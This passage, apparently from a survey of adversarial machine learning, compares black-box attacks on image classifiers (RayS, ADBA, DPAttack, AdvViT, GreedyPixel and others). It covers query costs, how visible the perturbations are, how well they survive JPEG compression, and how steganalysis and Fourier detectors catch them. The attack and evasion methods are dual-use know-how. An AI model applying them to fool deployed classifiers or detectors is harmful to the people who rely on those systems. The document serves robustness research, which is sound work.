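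The hierarchical version of RayS flips blocks of pixel values, while the naive version flips one value at a time. As in SignHunter, each block consists of consecutive values in a list, not a square in the image.

The check in step 3 saves most of the queries, because a useless flip takes one query instead of a whole binary search. The check is reliable only if the label stays changed once it has changed along a direction. If the line in that direction passes through a thin region of wrong labels and out again, the attacker may discard a flip that would have helped.

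Suppose the original margin loss is 0.36, ε is 0.05, and the list of pixels has four quarters. Raising every pixel in the first quarter by 0.01 lowers the margin loss by 0.04. Changing the second quarter the same way raises the loss by 0.01, changing the third raises it by 0.02, and changing the fourth lowers it by 0.01. The attacker can't see the margin loss or any of these changes in it.

| Signs of the four quarters | Distance checked | Label | New distance | Queries |
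|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 1.00 | wrong | 0.18 | 11 |
| − − + + | 0.18 | correct | – | 1 |
| + + − − | 0.18 | wrong | 0.09 | 9 |
| − + − − | 0.09 | correct | – | 1 |
| + − − − | 0.09 | wrong | 0.06 | 8 |
| + − + − | 0.06 | correct | – | 1 |
| + − − + | 0.06 | wrong | 0.045 | 7 |

The attack succeeds after 38 queries, 31 of which are used for binary searches. An attacker who could see the margin loss would have tested the same seven patterns at full strength, made the same decisions and needed only seven queries.

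With ε at 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images on ResNet-50 and 98.9% on Inception v3. Sign-OPT succeeded on only 36.0% and 39.9%, but it was designed for the l2 norm.

### Comparing flips without measuring them

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the binary searches by comparing two flips directly. The attacker queries both at the best distance so far. If only one changes the label, its boundary must be closer, so the attacker keeps it. If both do, the attacker tries a shorter distance and adjusts it until one flip changes the label and the other doesn't. The attacker learns that the boundary for the flip it keeps is no farther than the last distance tried, but never learns the exact distance to either boundary.

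If the attacker always picks a distance at which half of all candidate flips would change the label, each attempt separates a random pair with probability 1/2, so separating a pair takes two attempts, or four queries, on average. This calculation treats the two distances as independent, but the measured figure was close, at 3.4 to 3.9 queries. On Inception v3, ADBA took 418 queries on average, compared with 672 for RayS in the same test.

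### Starting closer to the boundary

RayS and ADBA both start by shifting the whole image in one direction, and usually need a large change to fool the classifier. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which takes its first direction from the image itself. The attacker cuts the image into blocks, rewrites each one as cosine waves, and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. They then draw random noise with the same variation, turn it back into pixels and keep only the signs. None of these steps requires a query. On ResNet-50, these directions reached the decision boundary at an average distance of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for ADBA's starting point and 0.52 for RayS's.

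The noise is mostly low-frequency, so neighbouring pixels tend to share a sign. DPAttack treats each run of equal signs as one unit and flips groups of these units, whereas RayS and ADBA would split the runs. With blocks 8 pixels wide, the noise for an ImageNet image has about 11,000 runs, compared with 150,528 separate values.

The table shows success rates on 200 images per dataset, using the version of DPAttack that chooses a block size for each image. The ResNet-50 tests used ε = 0.05.

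| Classifier and query limit | Hierarchical RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50, 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| ResNet-50, 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| Robust ImageNet model, 1,000 | 44.5% | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Robust CIFAR-10 model, 1,000 | 20.5% | 20.0% | 21.0% |

DPAttack's lead is large when the query limit is very low and shrinks as the limit rises. The lead is small on the robustly trained models, and on CIFAR-10 DPAttack fools only one more image than RayS.

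DPAttack's lead depends on its search as well as its better start. On the robust ImageNet model with a limit of 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 45.0% of images from its usual start but only 37.0% from DPAttack's start. DPAttack's search succeeded on 50.5% from its own start. A patterned start evidently helps only if the later blocks follow the pattern.

### What the theory guarantees

Liu and colleagues also argue that sign-flipping attacks approximate the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Their first theorem is that, given enough random sign directions, one will probably point roughly along the gradient, but a cosine similarity of just 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image requires about 15 trillion directions.

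The theorem for hierarchical RayS is more relevant. If d is the final direction, it gives

(matching signs − mismatched signs) ≥ (sum of gradient sizes / upper bound on any one gradient size) × (1 − ϖ)

where ϖ is the total error from choosing blocks that weren't the best available. If ϖ reaches 1, the guarantee disappears. It can be weak even with no errors at all. When the average gradient size is a hundredth of the bound, for example, it promises only that 50.5% of the signs match.

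Two further theorems favour DPAttack's search over fixed halving, provided that neighbouring pixels tend to need the same sign and the starting direction already agrees slightly with the gradient. To support them, Liu and colleagues count how many runs overlap each region where the gradient keeps one sign, and find about one. But they also find that in convolutional networks, the strongest gradients change sign at almost every pixel. A one-pixel region always overlaps exactly one run, however badly that run matches the gradient, so the count is weak evidence. The measured success rates are better evidence that the method works.

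### Matching the patches of a transformer

A vision transformer cuts its input into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers before comparing them. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) presents AdvViT, an attack designed around this step. The attacker divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, expresses each as a sum of cosine waves and changes only the lowest 3 by 3 frequencies. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this leaves the attacker 5,292 values to choose.

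The attacker also weights each patch by the variance of its pixels, so that fur or foliage changes more than clear sky. The attacker then searches for the nearest boundary with Sign-OPT or, in AdvViT+, an improved version called Sign-OPT+. The table shows how often each attack found an adversarial example whose perturbation had an l2 norm below 5, on 100 images.

| Classifier | Sign-OPT+ | AdvViT+ |
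|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (transformer) | 68% | 84% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 45% | 72% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 46% | 60% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 53% | 70% |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 34% | 34% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 31% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 67% | 58% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 82% | 75% |

The changes helped on five of the six transformers and hurt on both convolutional networks, which fits the idea that blocks should match the model's input patches. But transformers may just be more sensitive to low frequencies, which would produce the same pattern.

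Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the attack's patch size directly only on DeiT-T, which reads images in 16-by-16-pixel patches. The average l2 norm was 3.18 when the attack also used 16-pixel patches, 3.65 with 8-pixel patches and 3.70 with 20-pixel patches. These results suggest that matching the model's patch size helps, but 20-pixel patches don't fit evenly into a 224-pixel image, and neither 8-pixel nor 20-pixel patches allow the attack to keep exactly 3/16 of the frequencies in each direction. Shifting the attack's 16-pixel grid by half a patch would be a cleaner test, because only the alignment would change.

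### How many more queries does it take?

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested score-based and label-only attacks on the same ResNet-50. Among random-search methods, the Square Attack did best with scores and RayS with labels only. The table compares untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05.

| | Attacker sees | Inception v3: failures | Mean | Median | ResNet-50: failures | Mean | Median |
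|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | scores | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| SignHunter | scores | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| RayS | label | 1.1% | 748 | 370 | 0.2% | 574 | 296 |
| ADBA | label | 0.3% | 418 | 149 | 0.0% | 249 | 102 |
| DPAttack | label | – | – | – | 0.0% | 180 | 39 |

The figures come from several papers with different test images, so small differences between them mean little. The limit was 10,000 queries, except for ADBA and DPAttack on ResNet-50, where it was 5,000. The lower limit hardly matters, because both attacks succeeded on every image.

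SignHunter and RayS flip nearly the same sequence of blocks, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the scores. RayS, which uses only labels, needs on average 1.6 times as many queries as SignHunter on Inception v3 and 4.4 times as many on ResNet-50. On the same two models, the best label-only attack in the table needs on average 2.1 and 2.5 times as many queries as the Square Attack. The medians differ more, by factors of 6.2 and 3.5, partly because a label-only attacker has to find the decision boundary before improving on it, while the Square Attack's stripes often succeed immediately.

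Having only labels doesn't always make an attack less successful. Chen and Gu tested five defended CIFAR-10 models with up to 40,000 queries per image. On two well-established defences, robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher under the label-only RayS attack than under the Square Attack, but on three newer ones it was 11 to 22 points lower. Chen and Gu suggest that a loss can be a poor measure of how close an image is to being mislabelled, whereas the distance to the boundary measures this directly.

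Losing access to scores hurts targeted attacks much more than untargeted ones. In the 2018 test by Ilyas and colleagues, it raised the median number of queries for targeted attacks by a factor of more than 200. Shifting every pixel the same way may lead to some wrong label, but rarely to a particular one. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested RayS on DenseNet-121 with 5,000 queries per image and an ε of 0.2, which is four times the usual limit. RayS failed on all 1,000 images. Their own attack takes its starting signs from the difference between the original and a picture of the target class, and alters that picture until one query confirms that the direction works. It succeeded on 40.2% of images with one such picture and 77.4% with 30.

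## How visible are the changes, and what does hiding them cost?

An attack can stay within its budget and still leave marks that anyone would notice. The l∞ norm limits how far each pixel value moves, but it takes no account of the pattern the changes make or of the picture underneath. At the usual ε of 0.05, an attacker could raise every pixel by about 13 of 255 levels, which makes a photograph slightly brighter, and few people would suspect anything. If the attacker instead raises one block by 13 levels and lowers the next by 13, the perturbation has the same l∞ norm and the same l2 norm, but the two blocks now differ by about 26 levels along a straight edge. (Some attackers don't try to hide at all and put an openly visible patch on the picture, which a later section covers.)

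### Why some blocks show more than others

A step of 26 levels between neighbouring pixels is easy to see in a clear sky, where neighbours may otherwise differ by only one or two levels, but hard to see in grass, where they often differ by dozens. This effect is called contrast masking. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) accounts for it with a measure that gives a change more weight where the original pixels vary little.

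The Square Attack places its squares at random, so they can land on smooth areas such as sky, where they are easier to see than on textured areas such as grass. A square can add red while reducing green and blue, which leaves a pinkish patch on a grey wall. The stripes that the attack starts with cover the whole picture. Superpixels should be harder to spot at the same ε, because their outlines follow edges already in the picture.

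### Measuring visibility

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images one small window at a time and averages the results. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) defines it as the product of three terms, which compare the windows' brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1. If a change leaves a window's average brightness alone and has nothing to do with the picture's own pattern, the score works out as

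SSIM ≈ (2σ² + C) / (2σ² + v + C)

where σ² is the variance of the original pixels, v is the variance of the change, and C is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Suppose the edge between two blocks runs through the middle of a window, so that half the pixels rise by 0.05 and half fall by 0.05. Then v is 0.0025. The score is 0.31 in a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.95 in a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 0.15. SSIM therefore captures contrast masking fairly well. But a window that lies wholly inside one block changes only in brightness and scores close to 1, so a picture with a few long, obvious edges can get a better average score than one with faint grain all over.

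*RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, contains adversarial images with an average SSIM of 0.85 at an ε of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The usual ε of 0.05 falls between 8/255 and 16/255. The researchers do not call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because SSIM measures distortion and not whether a person would notice it.

SSIM can also overstate how visible a change is. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes protecting photographs from misuse by video generators by altering them in a colour space designed around human vision. This method had the lowest SSIM of the six in one comparison, 0.80, and the researchers argue that this is because SSIM penalises colour changes that people hardly notice.

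LPIPS, another common measure, runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. A score of 0 means no difference. According to *R-LPIPS* (2023), any network can be used, and AlexNet, an early image classifier, has worked best. The drawback is that networks respond to changes people can't see, which is why adversarial examples exist. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) raises the question of whether such changes could also mislead LPIPS.

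### Asking people

In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) asked 127 people to rate how altered each picture looked, from 0 (not altered) to 1 (slightly visible), 2 (visible, but could fool some people) or 3 (very much visible). Some pictures were untouched, and the others came from four attacks that tried to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, with ε at 0.05.

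| Attack | Rated 0 or 1 |
|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82.34% |
| ECLIPSE | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 27.23% |
| Square Attack | 8.94% |

Participants rated the SimBA-DCT pictures very similarly to the untouched ones. More than half found the changes from SimBA and the Square Attack "very much visible".

SimBA and SimBA-DCT use the same search, so the gap between them must come from the shape of each step. A SimBA step with an l2 norm of 0.05 changes a single pixel value by 13 levels, which leaves a speck. SimBA-DCT spreads a step of the same size as a wave over one colour channel, which in a 224 by 224 image typically changes each value by about a twentieth of a level. After 400 such steps, each with a different wave, the total change to each value is typically about one level.

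People who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to everything, including the untouched pictures, but they ranked the attacks in the same order as the other participants. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. The question also made participants suspicious, and someone with no reason to look for tampering would probably notice less. The test covered only one pair of classes and one target model, ResNet152V2. Panebianco and colleagues recruited through a student mailing list and social media, and they assume that most participants were under 30.

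### Surviving compression

Websites often compress uploaded pictures, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. Panebianco and colleagues designed ECLIPSE to produce perturbations that survive compression and are hard to see. In each round, the attacker changes a sample of pixel values one at a time and records how the score for "dog" changes. They blur the resulting map of slopes, so that each measurement also covers the neighbouring pixels, and change the image in the direction given by the blurred map. They keep the new image if the dog score rises. As the attack goes on, they mostly sample regions that matter to a substitute classifier.

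This takes many queries. The median was 8,125, similar to SimBA's. SimBA-DCT and the Square Attack needed fewer, but the Square Attack failed on 13 of 150 images. The query counts and the compression results below come from attacks with ε at 0.1, twice the value used in the survey, so they don't describe the pictures that people rated.

| Attack | Lost less than 0.3 of confidence after JPEG | Lost less than 0.05 |
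|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.33% | 18.67% |
| Square Attack | 26.67% | 15.33% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.67% | 1.33% |
| SimBA | 4.00% | 2.00% |

Panebianco and colleagues count only the pictures in the right-hand column as surviving compression, and there ECLIPSE leads the Square Attack by about five pictures in 150. Their conclusion overstates the result by describing the 89% as adversarial successes. ECLIPSE stops once the dog score passes 0.5, so a picture whose score drops by 0.2 may end up near 0.3, and the classifier may no longer call it a dog.

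ECLIPSE's blur grouped neighbouring pixels, which reduced the number of queries and helped the changes survive JPEG compression, but made them easier to see. Without the blur, ECLIPSE needed a median of 12,870 queries, and only 0.67% of its images survived compression. When participants compared the two versions side by side, more than half found the blurred one more visible.

SimBA-DCT doesn't fit a simple trade-off between queries and visibility, because it was both faster than ECLIPSE and harder to notice. Its weakness was compression. That doesn't matter to an attacker who submits files directly to a classifier, but it does to one whose picture must first pass through a website. SimBA-DCT can also be less reliable, as the earlier l2 comparison with the Square Attack showed. (The same survey paper tests a detector based on image frequencies, which the next section covers.)

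### Changing one pixel at a time

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) changes one pixel at a time instead of a large block. The attack ranks the pixels by the size of a substitute model's gradient and works down the list. For each pixel, it tests all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels, which takes eight queries. It keeps the best combination if that lowers the margin loss, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged. It stops as soon as the label changes.

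GreedyPixel needs 8,192 queries to go through every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image once, and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 image. With ε at 4/255, it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, using 1,997 queries on average. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it can reach only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels within 20,000 queries, and it succeeded on 60% of images. Its success rate rose to 89.2% with a limit of 50,000 queries and 98.1% with 100,000. In the earlier test at the same ε, the Square Attack succeeded on almost every image within 10,000 queries.

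The extra queries make the changes very hard to see. Wang and colleagues asked 30 people which altered images they could not tell from the originals. The table shows the answers for ImageNet alongside the average SSIM and LPIPS scores. GFCS combines a substitute's gradients with queries, and BruSLe changes only about 50 pixels, without limiting how much each one changes.

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | Indistinguishable |
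|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel, ε = 4/255 | almost 1 | 0.0002 | 49 of 50 |
| GFCS, ε = 4/255 | 0.978 | 0.0229 | 43 of 50 |
| AutoAttack (white-box), ε = 4/255 | 0.955 | 0.0343 | 38 of 50 |
| GreedyPixel, no limit on ε | 0.985 | 0.0232 | 20 of 50 |
| BruSLe, no limit on ε | 0.977 | 0.0616 | 2 of 50 |

GFCS and BruSLe have almost the same SSIM, but people missed the changes in 43 of the GFCS images and only 2 of the BruSLe images. SSIM is averaged over the whole picture, so a few glaring dots barely affect it. LPIPS differs between those two attacks, but it is nearly the same for GFCS and the unlimited version of GreedyPixel, although people missed the changes in twice as many GFCS images. The similarity scores are averages over a larger set of images than people saw, which could explain small mismatches between the scores and what people noticed, but hardly ones this large.

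The two GreedyPixel rows also show that the attack needed more queries and succeeded less often when its changes had to be harder to see. Without a limit on ε, it took 980 queries on average and succeeded on 99.9% of images. With ε at 4/255 and a 20,000-query limit, it took 13,152 queries on average and succeeded on 60% of images.

Wang and colleagues say that their choice of pixels also helps hide the changes, because adversarially trained substitutes have large gradients around edges and textures, where contrast masking makes changes harder to see. The effect seems small, since taking the pixels in random order lowered SSIM only from almost 1 to 0.997 and raised LPIPS from 0.0002 to 0.0004. Most of the benefit probably comes from changing few pixels by small amounts.

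These tests did not compare GreedyPixel with the Square Attack, so they don't show how visible the squares would be at an ε of 4/255. Adjoining squares would differ by 8 levels instead of 26, which might be too little to notice in grass but perhaps not in a clear sky.

### Equal queries and equal visibility

A fair way to compare attacks is to give each the same number of queries and count only the successes that people would be unlikely to notice. Dai and colleagues did this with their Saliency Attack on 10,000 images, with ε at 0.05. They measured visibility by most apparent distortion (MAD), which models how people search for faint flaws and how they judge overall appearance when the flaws are obvious. Identical images score 0, and they treat a score of 30 or less as basically imperceptible. They chose MAD because an earlier study had found that it matched people's ratings of adversarial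 images better than other measures did.

| Attack | Success, 3,000 queries | Success with MAD ≤ 30, 3,000 queries | Success with MAD ≤ 30, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 98.3% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Square Attack, salient region only | 87.5% | 20.3% | 25.9% |
| Parsimonious | 92.4% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| TVDBA | 90.1% | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 13.6% | 46.0% |
| Saliency Attack | 84.3% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

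The Square Attack has nearly the highest success rate and by far the lowest rate of hidden successes. Allowing it ten times as many queries hardly helps, because it stops at its first success, which comes early for most images. The Boundary Attack, like most label-only attacks, starts from an image the classifier already misclassifies, so it uses its queries to shrink the perturbation. TVDBA includes SSIM in the quantity it minimises, but fewer than a quarter of its images pass the MAD test.

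Dai and colleagues chose both the measure and the threshold, which could favour their attack. But their attack also led for most of the run at thresholds of 20 and 40, and a gap of 77 percentage points is too large to depend on the exact threshold.

Restricting changes to the main object explains only a small part of this gap. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the search produced hidden successes on 86.2% of images with this restriction and 79.6% without it. It matters more that the Saliency Attack changes only 2.9% of pixels with the 3,000-query limit, while the Square Attack changes 99%.

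To make the changes less visible, Dai and colleagues accepted a lower success rate and, on Inception v3, about ten times as many queries on average as Andriushchenko and colleagues needed for the Square Attack. Dai and colleagues also varied the size of the starting blocks from 128 pixels down to 8, and found that smaller blocks made the changes less visible but took more queries. In one picture of a dog, the perturbation covered roughly the whole face with blocks of 128 pixels and concentrated on an ear with blocks of 16 or 32.

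### Looking for the smallest perturbation

*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (Xu, 2026) compares the Square Attack with smoothing methods, in which the attacker tests randomly disturbed copies of the current image and moves towards the ones that do best. Xu's own method, GS-PowerHP, shrinks the disturbances over time, so the attacker searches widely at first and then refines the result. The loss penalizes the size of the perturbation, and the attacker keeps the smallest successful one found in the run.

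Each attack targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the l2 norms below are twice what they would be on the scale used elsewhere.

| Dataset | GS-PowerHP: success | Mean l2 norm | Square Attack: success | Mean l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 4.68 | 100% | 9.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1.67 | 100% | 9.85 |
| ImageNet | 78% | 35.8 | 100% | 49.94 |

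On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack's perturbations were almost six times as large as they needed to be. The ImageNet comparison is less clear because GS-PowerHP's average leaves out the 22 images it failed on, which probably needed the largest changes. GS-PowerHP used about 14,000 queries on average to reach its smallest perturbation, while the Square Attack used 2,209 to reach its first success.

The Square Attack's norm depends more on the chosen budget than on the attack itself. Its average norm on ImageNet was 169.6 in the first version of the comparison, from November 2025, and 49.94 in the July 2026 revision, where its success rate was higher. The standard deviation in the revision was only 0.11, so every image received nearly the same amount of change, even though a budget large enough for the hardest of 100 images is too large for most of the others. When Xu ran untargeted attacks on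 a robustly trained ImageNet model, both methods always succeeded and their average norms were much closer, at 25.8 for GS-PowerHP and 27.23 for the Square Attack.

### How much of the trade-off is inherent?

The Square Attack's changes are visible partly by design. To save queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues use the perturbation budget "almost maximally at each step" and stop at the first adversarial example, so the attack never uses queries to make the perturbation smaller.

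After an attack succeeds, the attacker could make it less visible by restoring the original colours of any blocks it doesn't need. Testing each block once would take only 49 more queries for a grid of 49 blocks, or 784 for blocks 8 pixels wide. But at the first success the margin loss is often only just below zero, so restoring any block that helped would usually bring back the correct label. To restore more of the picture, the attacker would first have to lower the margin loss further, which takes more queries. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Xu added such a clean-up step to the Square Attack, so their results overstate how visible an attack with squares has to be.

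Part of this trade-off is harder to avoid, because one query on a block 32 pixels wide returns a single result for all 1,024 pixels. The attacker learns whether changing the whole block helps, but not which pixels are responsible. GreedyPixel shows how much that information helps. When Wang and colleagues ranked the pixels by the target's own gradient instead of a substitute's, the success rate on ResNet-50 within 20,000 queries rose from 60% to 86.1%, and the mean number of queries fell from 13,152 to 7,826.

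Combining attacks may raise the success rate and make the changes less visible. *DASH* (2025) blends the Square Attack, SignHunter, RayS and Sign-Flip. On CIFAR-10, the blend succeeded one to two percentage points more often than the best single attack and had the highest SSIM. But running four attacks presumably takes more queries than running one.

The stripes may also not always help enough to justify being so visible. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) introduces an attack called RIBA, which needed a much lower median number of queries than the Square Attack on ViT-B/16, a transformer. On Inception v3, the Square Attack was faster on most images. The researchers conclude that the stripes work poorly on transformers. An attacker facing a transformer could therefore start from the untouched picture, which would leave the background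 unchanged wherever no square lands and might require few extra queries.

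## Can a single altered image be detected from its pixels?

A detector that receives one image has no original to compare it with, so it has to look for patterns that harmless photographs rarely contain. Random noise is fairly easy to detect because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and noise makes them differ. Altering blocks disrupts this similarity much less, since all the pixels in a block change together. Even so, a simple detector can recognise images from the Square Attack when the budget is large, probably more because of the attack's stripes than its squares.

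### Counting changed differences

Raising one colour channel by 13 levels across a 50 by 50 square inside the picture changes 2,500 pixels but leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels within the square the same. Only the differences across the square's edge change, and these involve 4 × 50 = 200 pairs of pixels.

The square also contains 4,900 pairs of neighbouring pixels, 50 × 49 horizontal and as many vertical. If each pixel instead gets its own random sign, about half of these pairs have opposite signs, so about 2,450 of the differences inside the square also change, each by 26 levels.

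A uniform square with sides of s pixels changes 4s differences between neighboring pixels, or 4/s for each pixel it covers. That is 0.08 for a square 50 pixels wide and 1.3 for one 3 pixels wide, so the small squares late in a long attack leave a stronger trace relative to their area.

The table applies the same count to patterns that cover a whole 224 by 224 pixel channel, which has 99,904 neighbour differences. Each block, stripe or pixel has a random sign, and the counts are averages.

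| Pattern | Differences changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One sign for the whole channel | 0 | 0% |
| Blocks 32 pixels wide | 1,344 | 1.3% |
| Blocks 8 pixels wide | 6,048 | 6.1% |
| Vertical stripes 1 pixel wide | 24,976 | 25% |
| Single pixels | 49,952 | 50% |

The Square Attack's starting pattern of vertical stripes brings back much of the fine-scale trace that blocks avoid. The stripes change half of the differences between horizontally neighboring pixels and none of those between vertically neighboring ones. This imbalance is itself a clue, because few photographs vary much more from left to right than from top to bottom, though a picture of a fence might.

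Later squares paint over some of the stripes, but most attacks end too soon to remove them all. The median attack on ResNet-50 takes 11 queries, one for the stripes and ten for squares that each cover 5% of the picture. Even if the attacker kept all ten squares and none overlapped, the stripes would still cover half of the picture.

### Steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in a picture by changing its pixels slightly, and steganalysis looks for signs that someone has done so. The two problems are similar enough that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, used existing steganalysis methods to detect adversarial images. The simpler of their two methods, SPAM, works on the differences between adjacent pixels:

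1. Subtract each pixel from its neighbour in one direction, such as left to right.
2. Keep only the differences from −3 to 3, which are the most common in smooth areas.
3. For every pair of successive differences, record how often each value comes next. With seven possible values, this gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 probabilities.
4. Do the same in all eight directions. Average the four horizontal and vertical results, then the four diagonal ones, to get 686 numbers for the image.
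5. Train a classifier on these numbers, using clean and altered images.

Suppose a row of sky has the values 120, 120, 121, 121, 122 and 122. The differences between neighboring pixels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. If a block covers the whole row and raises it by 13, the differences stay the same, so SPAM's numbers do too. If each pixel moves up or down by 13 at random, the row might become 133, 107, 134, 134, 109 and 135. The differences are then −26, 27, 0, −25 and 26, and the usual run of small differences is gone.

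The second method, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 different ways and subtracts the prediction. This removes most of the picture's content and leaves mainly noise. SRM rounds the remainders to a few values and counts how often each combination of four adjacent remainders occurs. It produces 34,671 numbers per image, so it takes much longer to compute than the first method.

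Liu and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet images that they had altered with white-box attacks. These included the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and also DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. They trained a separate detector for each attack.

| | FGSM, ε = 8/255 | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM, attacks caught | 97% | 85% | 68% |
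| SPAM, clean images flagged | 3% | 14% | 30% |
| SRM, attacks caught | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| SRM, clean images flagged | 1% | 6% | 12% |

Giving more weight to pixels where the classifier's gradient is large, which a white-box attacker is most likely to change, improved these figures. This weighting needs access to the classifier, and it would probably do little against the Square Attack, which changes nearly every pixel.

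The SRM results may be too optimistic, because Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) could not reproduce them in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, their SRM detector caught between 65% and 80% of attacks, depending on the method. They suggest that their attacks were subtler, or that rounding the altered pixels to whole levels made a difference. SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis, caught 93% to 95%. Bonnet and colleagues trained all their detectors only on FGSM images, so this result shows that a detector can recognise attacks it was not trained on.

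Findings differ on attacks that make very small changes. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021) reports that SRM could not effectively detect one such attack, DDN, but Bonnet and colleagues' SRM detector caught 80% of DDN images, a higher rate than for any other attack they tried. DDN changed their images about twice as much as PGD did, which may explain the difference.

None of these tests included a block attack. Based on the count above, a lone square would probably be hard to detect with SPAM. Each of the 200 changed differences belongs to three runs of three successive differences, so the square affects about 600 of the roughly 99,000 horizontal and vertical runs in the channel. The stripes affect most of the horizontal runs, so they should be easy to detect. Both predictions come from counting, and a trained classifier could do better or worse.

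### Frequency analysis

Like the cosine transform in SimBA-DCT, a Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Each wave has a strength, called its magnitude, and a position, set by its phase. In most photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Independent random signs spread their energy evenly over all frequencies, so they show up most clearly among the fine waves, where the photograph's own waves are weak.

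Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, built a very simple detector on this idea:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel.
2. Keep the magnitudes and discard the phases. A 32 by 32 colour image gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.
3. Train a logistic regression on these numbers, using pairs of clean and attacked images. This method gives each number a weight and adds up the results.

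Fourier magnitudes are a sensible choice for detecting attacks with random positions, because moving a pattern around the image changes its phases but not its magnitudes. When Harder and colleagues trained the detector on phases instead, it failed against every attack they tested.

On CIFAR-10, the magnitude detector had an AUC of 0.997 for FGSM and 0.98 for PGD, both at ε = 0.03. Its AUC was only 0.61 for DeepFool and 0.56 for C&W, which is hardly better than guessing. SRM detected most images from these two attacks on the larger ImageNet pictures, so frequency magnitudes seem to miss information contained in the differences between neighbouring pixels.

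The shape of a block's spectrum depends on its width. A uniform square 50 pixels wide has about 0.6% of its energy in the upper half of the horizontal frequencies, compared with 50% for independent random signs. The stripes also have half of their energy there. Because they don't vary from top to bottom, all their energy falls on 224 of the 50,176 waves in a channel, which makes those waves far stronger than they would be in noise with the same total energy. A detector trained on examples can learn to measure those waves.

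### The 2021 tests on AutoAttack

In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) applied this method to AutoAttack with ε at 8/255, or about 0.03. Their image-only detector caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% of those on ImageNet.

They call the second figure "detection accuracy", but it leaves out false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was only 87.1 out of 100 on the same test. If half the test images were attacks, that score means the detector also flagged about 29% of the clean ones.

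This test also shows little about the Square Attack. In its standard mode, AutoAttack uses the Square Attack only on images where the earlier attacks have failed. Those attacks use gradients and rarely fail against an undefended model, so few if any of the test images can have contained squares.

Lorenz and colleagues also ran each attack separately and reported an F1 score for each. The table includes a second detector that also applies the Fourier transform to the classifier's internal feature maps, so it needs access to the model.

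| Detector and dataset | Improved PGD | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, CIFAR-10 | 94 | 60 | 64 |
| Image only, ImageNet | 82 | 60 | 78 |
| With feature maps, CIFAR-10 | 96 | 55 | 75 |
| With feature maps, ImageNet | 97 | 52 | 92 |

Against the Square Attack, the image-only detector scored 78 on ImageNet but only 64 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 score is poor because flagging every image would score 67 if half of them were attacks. It doesn't mean the detector was guessing, though, since tossing a coin would score about 50.

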